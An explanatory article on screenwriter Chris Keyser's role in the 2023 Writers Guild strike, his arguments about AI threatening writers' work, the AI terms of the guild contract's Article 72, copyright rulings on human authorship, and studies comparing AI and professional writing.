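# Chris Keyser on AI, Human Authorship and the Value of Writers' Work

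## Chris Keyser and how AI became an issue in the 2023 writers' strike

Chris Keyser (born 1960) is an American television writer and producer. He and David A. Goodman co-chaired the committee that negotiated for Hollywood's film and television writers in 2023, the year of their 148-day strike. Fortune (2023) counted the strike among the first major labor battles over generative AI, software that learns patterns from large collections of existing work and uses them to produce text, images or video. Keyser emerged from the strike holding that scripts need human authors, that AI threatens the value of those authors' work, and that only a contract backed by a union's power can protect writers. He had not mentioned AI when he first laid out the union's case to its members in early 2023.

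Keyser grew up on Long Island and went to Harvard College, where he was president of the debate council, and then to Harvard Law School. He spent a few years practicing law in New York and writing speeches for politicians, including Bruce Babbitt, who ran for president in 1988. That year he moved to Los Angeles with Amy Lippman, a writing partner he had met in a playwriting class. They created *Party of Five*, a drama about orphaned siblings that ran on Fox from 1994 to 2000. Keyser later created *The Society*, a mystery series that Netflix released in 2019 and canceled a year later. He also ran *Julia*, HBO's 2022 series about the cook Julia Child.

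Keyser's debating carried over into his union work. The fullest record of how he thinks about the strike is *Storytelling and the Strike* (2023), an episode of John August's screenwriting podcast, Scriptnotes. August, a screenwriter, also sat on the negotiating committee. In his strike speeches, Keyser repeatedly answered objections before the other side could raise them, which he told August is a debater's habit.

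Keyser joined the Writers Guild in 1989. According to a profile in Written By, the guild's magazine, his first experience with the guild was an arbitration that kept him and his writing partner at the time from losing a credit. He made political media for the 2007–08 strike and was president of the guild's western branch from 2011 to 2015. During those years, he and Goodman began planning an agenda for the coming decade. Keyser remembers its main points as how writers get paid, whether agents truly act for their clients, and whether the industry's three guilds could bargain together.

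### The guild, the companies and their contract

The Writers Guild of America (WGA) is a pair of allied unions, West and East, that bargain jointly for American film and television writers. They negotiate with the Alliance of Motion Picture and Television Producers (AMPTP), which represents the studios and streaming companies as a bloc. The WGA's *The AMPTP Playbook Won't Work* (2023), a partisan account, traces the alliance to the 1980s, when employers had tired of unions winning a good deal from one company and then holding the others to it.

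The contract between the two sides is the Minimum Basic Agreement (MBA), which sets minimum pay, credit rules and working terms. The MBA uses "literary material" to mean the scripts, outlines and other written work that earn a writer pay and credit. It also provides for residuals, the payments writers receive when a company reuses their film or program. Most studio scripts are works made for hire, so the employer owns the copyright from the start, and much of what a writer can still claim in a finished script comes from the MBA.

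The two sides renegotiate the MBA every three years, and missing a round hurts the guild because, as Keyser explained on Scriptnotes, the AMPTP tends to treat any provision the guild has left alone for a few rounds as settled. The guild had meant to take on streaming in 2020, but the pandemic shut the industry down and made a strike threat useless, so the guild put the issue off until 2023.

### A speech about streaming

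Keyser's opening speech to members went through twenty-two drafts, with notes from the board and the negotiating committee. In the final text (WGA, 2023), he said that writing was losing its value in every part of the business, and he blamed this mainly on the shift to streaming. Drawing on a survey of almost 7,000 members, he went through their complaints by type of writer. Screenwriters did free rewrites while the studio held back the payment due on delivery. Junior television writers moved between jobs that lasted only ten or twelve weeks. Showrunners, the writers in charge of a series, lost their staffs and then ran the show for eight to ten months with perhaps one person to help.

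Keyser criticized the mini room most harshly. In a mini room, a company hires a small group of writers for a short time to develop a series, often before approving it for production. He complained that companies paid writers the minimum rate for the most valuable weeks in a show's life and then sent them home. He called the mini room, together with short seasons and the separation of writing from production, "an existential threat to writer compensation and power". Within months, people were also calling AI "existential".

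Keyser proposed higher minimums, extra pay for mini rooms, guaranteed weeks of employment, a minimum staff size and better streaming residuals, which he estimated would together cost the companies less than 2% of their annual revenue. He reasoned that under the old broadcast model, companies kept a writing staff through the season because production required it, but this was only a norm, and they dropped it once it stopped suiting them. He concluded that the guild now had to turn norms into rules. The same reasoning fits human authorship fairly well, since the industry had always taken that for granted too, but Keyser did not make the connection in the speech.

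Keyser warned members that they were hearing only part of the agenda, and the rest included AI. According to White's *WGA Sets Its Pattern Of Demands For Looming Contract Talks*, the guild's formal list of aims for the talks included regulating material produced with "artificial intelligence or similar technologies", alongside items on option terms and payment schedules.

An item in that position is easy to lose. Keyser told August that a long list of demands is risky, because the companies can look for the point at which members will settle for most of it and give up the rest. In 2017, when he was also a co-chair, he had objected to the staff's proposed list as too long, but he saw no way to shorten the 2023 list.

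### The working group

A handful of members did much to get AI on the list. John Lopez, a film and television writer who belonged to the guild's AI working group, described the group's origins to Disconnect (2023). Friends in Silicon Valley had been showing him early generative tools. When OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, he wrote to friends on the guild's board that the issue could not wait three years for the next contract. He ended up on a committee that others had already started. Its members included August, Deric Hughes, Dan Robichaud and John Rogers, a physicist by training.

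Until then their discussions had been somewhat theoretical. Now they tried ChatGPT and its rivals, shared what they found online, and took the results to the guild's senior leaders in what Lopez calls a big call. Hughes, a member of the western guild's board, was the most alarmed. Haddon, in *Why AI Is the Most Important Issue in the Writers' Strike*, quoted him as saying that the threat was "fifty times worse than 2007", when the guild struck over the internet, and that within three years it could eliminate the guild as members knew it.

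Lopez remembers that the leaders understood the issue at once. Later, on the picket line, Keyser thanked him for alerting them. August, however, said on Scriptnotes that AI was "just a tiny little footnote" in the early plans, and that when he raised it in the negotiating committee, the response was roughly to ask whether they were really going to talk about this. The two accounts are compatible if a few leaders took the point while the larger committee was still focused on mini rooms and residuals. In *Reflections on the WGA Strike, AI and Where We Go from Here*, Lopez recalls worrying that so thorny a topic would be set aside as bigger issues took over. Keyser says the committee was "somewhat focused" on AI but did not know all that it would imply.

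### From counteroffer to central demand

On May 1, as the talks were failing, the guild published a two-page sheet that set each of its proposals beside the companies' answer. It listed three rules on AI that the guild had proposed for projects under the MBA: AI could not write or rewrite literary material, AI could not serve as source material (the existing work on which a script draws), and no one could use writers' MBA work to train AI. The companies rejected the proposal and offered annual meetings to discuss advances in technology. The strike began on May 2.

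August later said that the companies "did not even want to talk to us about AI". The sheet shows that they did make a counteroffer on AI, though they made none on viewing figures or on pension contributions for writing teams. The counteroffer was a yearly meeting, which would have bound nobody, and the guild's leaders took the refusal as a sign that the companies had plans for AI. The companies may have had no such plans. The interviewer for TheWrap's *WGA's Chris Keyser and David Goodman* said that the studios avoided the subject because so much of the technology was still hypothetical.

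Whatever the motive, the issue quickly drew attention. On May 5, in the strike's first week, Coyle (2023) published *A.I. is one of the main reasons that Hollywood writers are on strike*. Lopez had gone to the picket line prepared to explain AI to colleagues, but concluded that no explanation was needed after seeing a young comedy writer with a sign reading "ChatGPT doesn't have Childhood Trauma". Reporters who interviewed August about AI would stop recording and tell him that the same thing was happening in their own trade. The Directors Guild, which had shown little interest in AI, now felt obliged to include something on it in its own deal with the companies. August thought the language was weak, and says that it angered the writers and drew still more attention to AI.

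AI also helped Keyser explain the writers' case. Members had been asking him for a bumper sticker since the first meetings, and the closest he had come was a line about putting money back in writers' pockets and power back in their hands. He told August that during the strike the separate grievances began to merge into one argument about companies that wanted fewer writers and more output, and that AI made this argument easy to grasp. It also linked the writers to workers everywhere who feared that a machine might replace them. He called AI "a gift in some ways" and the companies' handling of it a huge mistake.

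A skeptic could take this as an admission that the guild played up AI because it was useful. Keyser seems to have expected the suspicion. He said that the guild had not overhyped the danger and, speaking of the campaign in general, that its story was closer to documentary than to fiction. The dates partly support him. The working group existed before ChatGPT, and the demand was on the formal list before the strike began, so the guild did not invent the concern for the strike. Both men attribute the issue's sudden prominence more to the companies' refusal and the public's fear than to any plan of their own.

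It is harder to know whether an early concession would have kept AI a small issue. Keyser and August were speaking for the winning side in the week of ratification, and the only evidence of the companies' view is August's remark that they have largely acknowledged the error. The delay certainly gave the guild time. Its first proposals did not require companies to tell writers when they were handing over AI-generated material. The guild added that demand later and won it. The companies conceded much less on AI training. The ban proposed on May 1 is not in the final contract, which reserves each side's rights on the question.

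Keyser told TheWrap that the AI discussions were easier than others once he and his colleagues met with executives individually, and that the legal wording took time at the end. The strike stopped on September 27. In October, members ratified the new contract with 99% in favor, according to the page for WGA's *This Labor Day, We Are All in This Together* (2023).

### What Keyser has said about AI, and what he has done since

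Keyser's known remarks on AI all date from August to October 2023 and would fill a few pages. The earliest is a single sentence from about a hundred days into the strike, when The Hollywood Reporter asked what the guild might concede. Keyser said that the guild's demands allowed some variation, but that the language on AI needed great care so that AI would "not have the power to replace writers".

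On September 4, Keyser recorded a Labor Day video for members. Movieguide's *WGA Leader Reiterates Union's Concerns in Special Labor Day Message* quotes the passage in which he lists six issues as existential for some or all writers. The list mentions AI only briefly, as "the threat of AI". In the same video, he used the phrase "fight to save writing itself", which TheWrap quoted, to describe the strike as a whole rather than the dispute over AI.

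The two longer statements came after the strike. One is his answer to TheWrap in the days after the deal, about what the contract protects and what it leaves undecided. The other is his conversation with August, which Scriptnotes released on October 10, where he admits how much he had to learn. He had not understood at the outset that the studios, which own the copyrights in writers' scripts, pose a different and more complicated problem than technology firms, which have no rights in them. The guild's site has only short summaries of two further strike videos, WGA's *Where We Are and Where We're Going* (2023) from June and WGA's *Writing Is Our Home* (2023) from July, and neither summary mentions AI.

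Keyser left little on record about AI, and some of what people remember as the guild's case on it came from others. August gave many of the press interviews about it and spoke on an AI panel for the Federal Trade Commission. Lopez made the moral argument about training at far greater length than Keyser did.

The guild gave Keyser and Goodman its Morgan Cox Award for service in 2024. WGA (2024) announced the award that March, for a ceremony on April 14. The Written By profile marks the same occasion, although its web page is dated January 2026. In it, Keyser talks about his partnership with Goodman and the need to repay good fortune, but doesn't mention AI. No remarks by him about AI from 2024 to 2026 were found, though some may exist.

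Keyser was not on the committee that WGA (2025) named for the 2026 negotiation. Its co-chairs were Danielle Sanchez-Witzel and John August, who three years earlier had explained to his colleagues why AI belonged on the list.

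## Keyser's case that AI threatens writers and the worth of their work

Keyser never set out his argument about AI in one place. It has to be assembled from a few speeches, two interviews and the conversation with August. Reconstructed from those remarks, it runs roughly as follows, though Keyser never put the steps in this order or joined them up himself:

1. Film and television companies want more output for less money.
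2. They have already cut writing into shorter jobs for fewer people.
3. AI would let them go further, because a few writers with a machine could do work that many writers used to share.
4. Companies give ground only when refusing costs them more than agreeing.
5. The longer the guild leaves a matter alone, the harder it becomes to change.
6. So the guild must get limits on AI into the contract early, and must be willing to strike for them.

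On Scriptnotes, Keyser said that companies could replace creativity spread among a reasonable number of writers with "very few writers and a machine". He would be right even if studios kept employing writers, as long as they needed fewer of them. Companies had already used mini rooms to pay a staff for ten weeks instead of a season, which showed how this might happen.

In a 2023 speech, Keyser told guild members that employers concede nothing out of fairness or compassion, and say yes only when they understand "the cost of saying no". Being right did not help the guild in negotiations. Goodman used to joke about a chief executive who wanted no more speeches on why the guild's case was true.

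Keyser made his point about delay when discussing streaming, and applying it to AI is an inference, though an easy one. There is also another reason to act quickly, which Keyser did not give. A strike hurts companies because they run out of scripts. If a few people using AI could keep scripts coming, a company would need far fewer people willing to work through a strike, and refusing the guild's demands would hurt it less. The guild would then have the least bargaining power when it most needed a rule on AI.

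### What Keyser says about AI's ability

Keyser says almost nothing about how well AI writes. When he speaks of companies replacing "original creativity", he implies that originality comes from people, but he doesn't argue the point. He doesn't predict whether a model will ever write a good episode.

Keyser's argument is stronger because he doesn't claim that AI writes badly. That claim would weaken as models improved, and people could ask why writers should fear a bad competitor. His argument requires only that AI be cheap and that employers find its work acceptable. Television companies buy scripts for other people to watch, and some may not care much about quality. On the hundredth day of the strike, Keyser told The Hollywood Reporter that Amazon and Apple could stop making programs without any effect on their bottom line. He was explaining why the companies' interests in the strike differed,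 but if he is right, such companies could presumably also tolerate worse shows.

After the deal, Keyser agreed with TheWrap that nobody yet knew AI's full effects on the industry, and he told August that the companies "made us afraid of it in ways that we hadn't been before". His argument is therefore weak as a forecast, but it is a better reason to bargain early, because an unnecessary clause uses up some of the guild's bargaining strength, while a missing one might lead to members losing their jobs. This supports having some limit on AI, but not any particular limit.

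Keyser's candor does more to weaken the guild leaders' view that the companies' refusal signaled plans for AI. He describes an AMPTP that answers nearly every demand with standard raises and a few sweeteners, so the companies would have refused out of habit alone.

Calling AI "a gift" to the strike's story doesn't make the story false. But tying AI so neatly to mini rooms and shrinking staffs makes it easy to blame AI for losses with other causes.

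### Should a job go if AI does it better?

Techdirt's *The Writers' Strike Makes Sense; Their Demands About AI, However, Do Not* backed the writers on pay but rejected their position on AI. Its author, who had done the work himself, estimated that ChatGPT could produce in three minutes the loglines, character lists and treatments that take a screenwriter weeks or months. He argued that a writer should lose the job if AI can do it better. He compared the guild to the British print unions of 1986, whose year-long strike to defend hot-metal typesetting against desktop computers changed nothing.

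A newspaper reads the same whichever machine set the type, but people disagree about whether the same is true of a script. Keyser expects studios to switch to AI once it is cheap and good enough, even if it isn't better. The article also assumes that writers will keep the time they save and spend it writing scenes, the part they enjoy. One commenter replied that studios already hired half a dozen writers for four weeks and left the showrunner to finish alone. The commenter expected that with AI, studios would hire the six for two weeks to write prompts.

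Another commenter suggested paying for the work done, so that one writer who made fifty pitches with AI would earn about as much as five writers used to earn for making ten each. The article's author replied to critics in the same thread that writers should get a percentage of every film. That concedes a good deal to the critics, because faster tools won't secure a percentage for writers, who would still need the union to bargain for it.

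The objection still applies wherever AI writes as well as a person. Keyser gives no reason why an audience should pay more for human work it cannot tell apart from a machine's.

### How AI writing compares with professional work

Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon (2025), in *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books*, tested this on literary prose. They hired 28 writers from leading American master's programs in creative writing to write excerpts of up to 450 words, each in the style of one of 50 celebrated authors. Three AI models (GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro) received the same instructions, which included twenty sample passages and a detailed description of the excerpt's content. The 28 writers and 516 college-educated general readers then made 10,920 judgments, comparing human and AI excerpts in pairs without knowing which was which. The writers never judged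 their own work.

When the models had only the instructions, the expert readers strongly preferred the human excerpts, with odds ratios of 0.16 for faithfulness to the author's style and 0.13 for quality. A ratio of 1 means no preference, and anything lower favors the human. General readers had no clear preference on style (1.06) and already favored AI on quality (1.82).

The researchers then fine-tuned GPT-4o, or trained it further, on the complete works of 30 living authors, with a separate model for each. This time the experts favored AI as well. The researchers estimate that the AI excerpt had a 58% chance of winning on quality among experts and 70% among general readers, and a higher chance on style. Fine-tuning a model and generating 100,000 words of raw text cost a median of $81 per author. One of the human writers would have charged about $25,000 for a manuscript of that length, although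 the AI figure excludes the human labor of turning raw text into a book.

*Can Good Writing Be Generative?* (Chakrabarty and Dhillon, 2026) appears to describe the same experiment with a smaller group of general readers, so it is not independent support. But it adds interviews with the expert writers, some of whom lost confidence in their own taste when they learned that they had preferred the machine's work. Chakrabarty and Dhillon call this an "identity crisis".

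It is unclear how far these results carry over to television. A 450-word excerpt is much shorter than a season of episodes, and people had already decided what each excerpt would contain. The general readers also agreed with one another only slightly more often than chance. Still, imitating another author's style is close to what television staff writers do when they match the voice of a show someone else created. The effect of fine-tuning matters most for Keyser's case. Expert opinion turned in the model's favor once it had been trained on an author's complete works, and studios own large archives of their writers' scripts. If the result holds for scripts, which nobody has shown, studios already have the material to train a model whose writing they would accept.

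The evidence on scripts is thinner. In *Skill Training with Corruption and Reconstruction Loop*, Li, Yin and colleagues (2026) used professional scripts from successful TikTok short dramas, which are serials told in very brief episodes. They reduced each script to an outline and had an AI model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, rebuild the episode. A second AI agent compared the result with the original, and the system turned the differences into written rules for the next attempt. After training on twenty series, the system matched professionals on several points of technique. For instance, the share of its episodes that ended mid-action rose from 34% to 67%, compared with 62% for human scripts.

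Such measures count techniques and don't show whether a script is good, so the researchers also had five readers compare scripts blind. The readers preferred the trained system's scripts to those from the same model without the rules in 49 of 75 judgments. The professional screenwriter on the panel preferred the trained system's script to the human original in 9 of 15 pairs, a margin that chance could easily produce. The panel was small, and two of its members had co-written the paper.

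In that experiment, a machine wrote scenes from a human story, which is close to the division of labor Keyser feared. Li and colleagues also note that experts may be reluctant to write down what they know, for fear that others will "distill" it. Their method avoids this problem by learning from finished scripts, so writers would not stop it by withholding their cooperation, as strikers do.

*Fabula* (2026), a paper on a storytelling tool developed with writers, lists well-known weaknesses of unaided models, including cliché, missing subtext and moralizing endings, but adds that newer models seem to be improving.

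All these comparisons hid the author's identity, which matters to readers. Haverals and Martin (2025), in *Everyone prefers human writers, including AI*, showed 556 people and 13 AI models passages by the French writer Raymond Queneau alongside versions by GPT-4, sometimes with the labels swapped. Both the people and the models favored whichever version was labeled human. University of Michigan researchers found that people enjoy identical writing less when they think AI helped produce it, according to the university's alumni association in *Readers Less Favorable Toward AI-Generated Creative Writing, Berg Research Finds* (2026).

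One answer to Techdirt, which Keyser never used, is that audiences may value a work partly because a person wrote it. This helps writers only if someone tells the audience, and Chakrabarty and colleagues warn that a low enough price might win people over anyway.

### What has happened to writers' jobs

Writers' pay was falling well before AI could have affected it much. In March 2023, the Los Angeles Times article *Despite streaming boom, median writer pay has fallen in last decade* reported guild figures showing that screenwriters' pay had dropped 14% in five years after inflation. That fits Keyser's claim that companies were already economizing on writers.

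The steep fall in employment came later. If companies were replacing writers with machines, the clearest sign would be smaller staffs on the remaining shows. WGA's *Writer Employment Snapshot* gives the number of series under the guild's contract, and TheWrap's *TV Writing Jobs Fell 42% in the Year After Hollywood Strikes* gives the number of writing jobs. The earlier job total and the ratio in the last column are calculated from their figures.

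| Season | Series | Writing jobs | Jobs per series |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022–23 | 362 | 3,138 | 8.7 |
| 2023–24 | 228 | 1,819 | 8.0 |

Writers lost 1,319 jobs between the two seasons. If staffs had stayed the same size, the drop in the number of series would still have removed about 1,160 of them, or 88%. Smaller staffs account for the other 160 or so. AI might have contributed to those losses, but so might shorter orders or a different mix of shows, and the strike had shortened the season. Jobs at the level of co-executive producer and above fell by 40%, almost the same rate as the total, so beginners did not bear most of the loss.

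The guild blamed the decline of cable, the streaming companies' retreat from heavy spending, and the studios' slowness to settle the strike. It did not mention AI. Keyser had not mentioned it either when he told August in 2023 that fewer shows and fewer working writers were "very possible", because the boom years of television were probably over and companies had been saying so since before the strike. The number of American scripted series did fall in 2024, by 24% to 481, according to the research firm Ampere Analysis, cited in MediaPost's *TV Jobs Have Fallen By Nearly Half*.

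Employment for writers has not obviously improved since. WGA (2025) told members in April that 15% fewer screenwriters were working. WorldPing's *TV & Film Scribes Aren't Spinning A Tale This Time*, a brief of a Deadline report, puts the number of western guild members with any earnings in 2025 at 27% below the peak three years earlier. These totals cannot separate the effects of AI from those of a shrinking industry. Staffs that kept getting smaller while the number of series held steady would be a better sign of AI's effect, but the published figures don't go far enough to show whether that is happening. The damage Keyser expected from AI remains a prediction.

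### Allies, assets and enemies

Keyser's message to the companies in the hundredth-day interview was that writers were their allies and their "asset", "the way in which you create value", and should have a fair share of that value. His explanation for why a company would want to be rid of the people who make its money is, in effect, that savings show up sooner than their consequences. Wall Street was pressing the companies for cash and growth, he said, and some were boasting about what they had saved during the strike, although the money saved would be little use to a studio with nothing to show the next year.

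In a Labor Day message, Keyser called the holiday a celebration of "the dignity and value of those who work" and described the 171,000 striking writers and actors as "irreplaceable", according to the transcript in Bleeding Cool's *SAG-AFTRA President Fran Drescher, WGA Share Labor Day Messages*. He told August that AI had linked writers to other workers. He said that everyone worries about no longer mattering, then wondered whether everyone really does, and added that maybe they should.

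AI could separate writers' economic worth from their dignity as workers. If a machine brought in the same money, writers would no longer be indispensable, but their dignity would be unchanged. By Keyser's own account, appeals to dignity move guild members and other unions, whose support he came to regard as critical to winning the strike, but not companies. These appeals therefore put pressure on companies indirectly, by making it more expensive to refuse the writers' demands.

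The same Labor Day video drew an attack from the left. Keyser listed "the threat of AI" among issues that were existential for some or all writers, and a few minutes later called writers the companies' "creative partners, first and foremost". The World Socialist Web Site argued that nobody who meant the first statement could make the second about companies trying to break the strikers, and concluded that the leaders were preparing to sell out the strike. It also criticized Keyser for having worked for Bruce Babbitt, who as governor of Arizona had sent the National Guard against striking copper miners. That history may bear on Keyser's loyalties, but it doesn't show that his two statements conflict.

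A writer can depend on a studio for a living and still have reason to fear what it will do next. Keyser saw conflict and partnership as stages, and he quoted David Young, a veteran guild official, as saying that "first you have to make war, and then you have to make peace". The early speeches were meant to rouse the members. Later he cast the AMPTP as the villain, partly to spare the chief executives, because he expected that they would have to make the deal. In September several of the executives told him and Goodman by phone that a different offer was coming. Keyser told TheWrap that once he saw it, he knew the two sides had left the phase of "posturing and power playing". By his account, the executives were respectful at the end and called to acknowledge that the guild had fought for something it needed.

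The deal shows that partnership was possible, but it doesn't fully answer the objection. If companies yield only when refusing would cost them too much, they will remain partners only while that is true, and the guild has to prove it again every three years. Keyser seems to have understood this. In the video he asked his creative partners for more than goodwill. He wanted contract language without "a one-to-one ratio of promises to loopholes".

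## What it means for the author of a script to be a person

Keyser had asked for contract language without loopholes, and the AI terms the guild won in 2023 start from the premise that a writer is a person. But "author" has three meanings in film and television, and under one of them the author is usually a company.

In ordinary speech, the author of a script is whoever made the creative choices, such as what happens and how the characters talk. On a television series, that can be a whole room of writers. Fewer of them may count as authors under the contract. Under the WGA's *Screen Credits Manual*, a writing credit is for authorship of "the work the audience sees on screen". When writers dispute a film's credits, three independent arbiters compare the drafts and decide. In copyright law, the author of a typical studio script is the studio, because the script is a work made for hire.

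John Rogers, a member of the guild's AI working group, co-created the series *Leverage* and its sequel. He learned from a database in The Atlantic that OpenAI and other developers had trained their models on 116 episodes of his work, according to WGA West's *Summary of Ex Parte Meeting on May 14, 2025* (2025), a letter to the US Copyright Office. A writer in that position who doesn't hold the copyright has a grievance as a creative author but usually can't sue for infringement, and the MBA binds the studios but not OpenAI.

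Besides residuals, the MBA reserves separated rights for the writer of original material. In film, according to the WGA's guide, these include the rights to publish the script, stage it as a play after a waiting period, and be paid for sequels. If nobody produces the script within five years, the writer has two years to buy it back. All of this depends on who counts as the writer under the contract, so the guild had good reason to keep a machine from counting as one.

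### Human authorship in copyright law

The Copyright Office stated in March 2023 that only humans can be authors of protected work, and WGA West supports that position. When Stephen Thaler, a computer scientist, tried to register a picture with his AI system as its sole author, the Office refused. In March 2025, a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the refusal, holding that the Copyright Act requires a human author. The Supreme Court declined to hear the case a year later.

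Thaler had pointed out that companies count as the authors of works made for hire. The court answered that the statute only "considers" the employer the author, and that a person must still have made the work.

The U.S. Copyright Office concluded in a January 2025 report that writers who use AI can still claim copyright in whatever they themselves wrote, modified or creatively arranged. It found that prompts alone gave users too little control over the output to make them its authors, at least with the tools then available. The Office decides case by case how much human work is enough. A studio whose script came mostly from AI may therefore own the copyright in only parts of it.

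### Keyser's summary and the contract text

Days after the deal, Keyser told TheWrap that the guild had won "deep meaningful protections". He said that AI doesn't count as literary material, that only a person can be the credited writer, and that nothing can cut into that writer's pay. The contract text in WGA (2023), which puts the AI rules in a new Article 72, mostly matches his description.

The companies agree in Article 72 that AI is not a person and so cannot be a "writer", and that written material it produces is not literary material under this or any earlier MBA. If a writer uses generative AI with the company's consent, however, the result counts as literary material, including any AI text the writer has put into it. Whether a machine-written scene is literary material therefore depends on whether a writer delivers it with permission or a studio supplies it.

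Keyser's second point is true of any credited writer, but Article 72 does not require every script to have a human writer. A law firm's summary, DLA Piper's *Inside the WGA and AMPTP collective bargaining agreement* (2023), lists a rule that AI cannot write or rewrite literary material. The guild had proposed that rule before the strike, but the final text does not include it, and a company can still generate a script with AI.

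The rule that AI text is not literary material could have hurt writers' pay if it had been the only rule, because AI text could then have been treated like a novel, which also comes from outside the MBA. A writer who adapts a novel has a lower minimum than the writer of an original script and usually gets no separated rights. A speaker in LAist's *Writers say AI terms in WGA deal set guardrails for the industry* explained that AI output "does not stand on its own" and so cannot be treated like a book to be adapted.

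Article 72 applies this when a company gives a writer unpublished AI text and tells the writer to base a script on it. The text does not count as assigned material when the company works out the writer's pay, or as source material when the guild determines credit, and it cannot disqualify the writer from separated rights. Keyser's claim about compensation therefore holds for the minimum fee on a given job, but not for the number of jobs or the higher fees that agents negotiate.

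The company must also tell the writer that the material came from AI. The guild describes this duty more broadly than the contract does. The summary in WGA (2023) applies it to any materials that AI generated or that incorporate AI-generated material, and *Writers and Artificial Intelligence*, a WGA guide for members, adds AI-generated notes. Under Article 72, the duty arises only when a company gives a writer AI-produced written material and tells the writer to use it as the basis for a script. This would not obviously cover an executive's AI-written notes on an existing draft. It would not obviously cover a script by an earlier writer who used AI with permission either, because the contract treats that script as the writer's own work.

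Writers who want to use AI need the company's consent and must follow its policies. The company can refuse consent in order to protect its copyright. It cannot make a writer use a program such as ChatGPT to write, although it can require software that generates no written material, such as a plagiarism detector.

### A studio hands a writer an AI draft

Suppose a studio generates a screenplay with AI for a film costing at least $5 million, gives it to a writer with no other material, and asks for a rewrite. *Hollywood Unions Take Different Approaches to AI Protections* (2023) reports that writers feared this in 2023 because revision pays much less than a first script. Article 72 gives a nearly identical example.

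The table uses the minimums in force until May 1, 2027, from WGA's *Schedule of Minimums* (2026). Its middle column assumes that, without the clauses, the studio could treat the AI draft as an existing screenplay from outside the guild's jurisdiction.

| | Without the clauses | Under Article 72 |
|---|---|---|
| Minimum pay | $46,152 | $126,899 |
| Credit | Probably for the screenplay only, unless the writer creates a substantially new story | Eligible for "Written by", which covers story and screenplay |
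| Separated rights | None, unless the writer creates a substantially new story | Eligible, because the AI draft does not count against the writer |

The higher figure comes from the rates in AMPTP's *2026 WGA Basic Agreement Wage Rate Tables* (2026). The company owes $103,822 for a screenplay, plus $23,077 because the writer officially started with no assigned material. The clauses raise the minimum by $80,747, to about 2.75 times the rewrite fee. On a film costing less than $5 million, the writer would get at least $61,990 instead of $30,273.

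The 2026 contract created a separate minimum of $57,500 for a "page-one rewrite", in which a writer replaces all or nearly all of a script. This minimum applies only if the writer's contract uses that term, and it is still less than half of what Article 72 requires for the AI draft.

In television, the difference can be smaller. If AI supplies only the story for an hour-long prime-time network episode, the company must still pay at least $47,460 for a story and teleplay, rather than the $31,225 minimum for a teleplay alone.

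The first person to work on the film script in effect becomes its first writer. If the studio later hires a second writer to revise it, that writer's minimum is the ordinary rewrite fee, and the guild considers the first writer's version when it determines credit. A screenwriter who already charges far more than the minimum would benefit mainly from the credit and the separated rights.

### Where the protection is weaker

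A writer who gets permission and lets AI do most of the work can still collect the full fee and qualify for credit and separated rights. Article 72 makes sure that the credited writer is a person, but it sets no minimum share of human writing, so that person may not have made most of the creative choices. The studio may have more reason than the guild to object, since it could end up with a script that copyright only partly protects.

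If a writer uses AI without the company's consent, the company could argue that it owes nothing for the part the AI produced, because AI-assisted pages count as literary material under a clause that applies only when the company has consented. Article 72 does not specify a penalty.

A company's undisclosed use of AI is harder to police. In the film example, a studio that hid the origin of its draft could save $80,747. The guild can ask each company at least twice a year for a meeting about its use of AI, and it keeps its legal right to seek information needed to enforce the article, but it still has to suspect undisclosed use first. WGA West has looked to copyright registration for help, because applicants are supposed to disclaim AI-generated parts of a work. In 2025 it asked the Copyright Office for a confidential way to report employers who had not done so, and for easily searchable disclaimers.

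By then the guild had met with every major studio individually. Written By reported that the guild had seen no evidence that the studios were using AI to generate written material or assigning writers to work with it. However, a company hiding its AI use would be unlikely to disclose it at a meeting.

Another gap is that the pay and credit rules cover only AI text that nobody has published or otherwise exploited. Companies promise not to evade the rules by publishing such text, but the guild would have to prove that evasion was the motive. A company that sold AI-written novels as a genuine business and later adapted one could presumably treat it like any other book.

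The protection is weakest when a company hires no writer at all. Mike Schur, who created *The Good Place* and sat on the negotiating committee, worried in 2023 that before the next contract the companies might decide "we don't need you". Article 72 would not stop them, because its pay rules apply only once a writer takes the job.

Another part of the 2023 deal gives television series some protection by requiring at least three writer-producers on most shows. However, DLA Piper notes that the staffing rules do not apply when one writer or one team writes every episode. One writer could therefore use AI, with the studio's consent, to produce a whole season, which is close to the "very few writers and a machine" that Keyser feared.

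Copyright gives studios a stronger reason to hire a writer. If a script has no human author, rivals may be free to copy its plot and dialogue, even though copyright could still protect the human work in the finished film. Once a studio hires a guild writer to rework the script, Article 72 of the guild's contract requires it to pay at least the minimum for a full screenplay. But an executive could do some of the necessary human work instead, and a company might not care much if rivals copy a cheap show that few people will watch twice.

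### Training AI on existing scripts

Keyser treated the use of old scripts to train AI as a separate question, and told TheWrap that the answer depended on who was doing it. He thought writers and studios were "on the same side" against firms such as OpenAI, which do not own the scripts. When a studio does the training, it holds the copyright but the writers have contractual rights, and he said it was unclear how the two fit together. He favored letting each side keep its rights and negotiating when those rights conflicted.

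Article 72 of the MBA reserves both sides' rights over AI training, although the guild's 2023 summary mentions only the guild's right to argue that the MBA or other law prohibits it. The article also gives an example of how a writer might argue, based on separated rights in television. WGA explains that television writers with these rights own all the rights in their material that the MBA does not assign elsewhere, including the rights to turn it into a play, a film or a book. Such a writer could claim that the company never acquired the right to use the material to train AI. The studio could reply that its copyright lets it copy its own scripts. The example does not mention film writers, whose separated rights come from a different part of the contract, so they would have to rely on the general reservation.

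Writers needed the studios, as copyright owners, to act against outside AI companies. In December 2024, the guild wrote to the heads of seven companies, including Disney, Netflix and Sony, according to WGA's *Artificial Intelligence*. It wanted them to "come off the sidelines", as Written By put it.

Disney and Universal sued the image generator Midjourney in June 2025, and Warner Bros. Discovery filed its own suit that September. The three also sued MiniMax, the Chinese maker of a video generator. The lawsuits fit Keyser's view that studios and writers have a common opponent, but they center on images of characters such as Darth Vader and Superman, not on scripts. Article 72 gives writers no share of any damages. The guild has also supported other copyright owners in court, joining two briefs in October 2026 that backed The New York Times against Microsoft and OpenAI. The actors', directors'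 and musicians' unions joined one of them.

Writers and studios can agree that an AI company should not take scripts without permission and still disagree about what happens when it offers to pay. The studio can sell a license, and writers then need a contractual right to a share of the money.

### What changed in 2026

The 2026 MBA keeps the 2023 protections and requires a company to notify the guild in writing if it licenses literary material to train a generative AI system that will create new outputs (WGA, 2026). The duty applies only if the buyer is unaffiliated, the company receives compensation, and the system is commercially available to the public. The guild can then request a meeting to discuss the license, including "remuneration, if any".

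A studio that trains a private model on its own archive does not have to give this notice, an important omission given the fine-tuning experiments.

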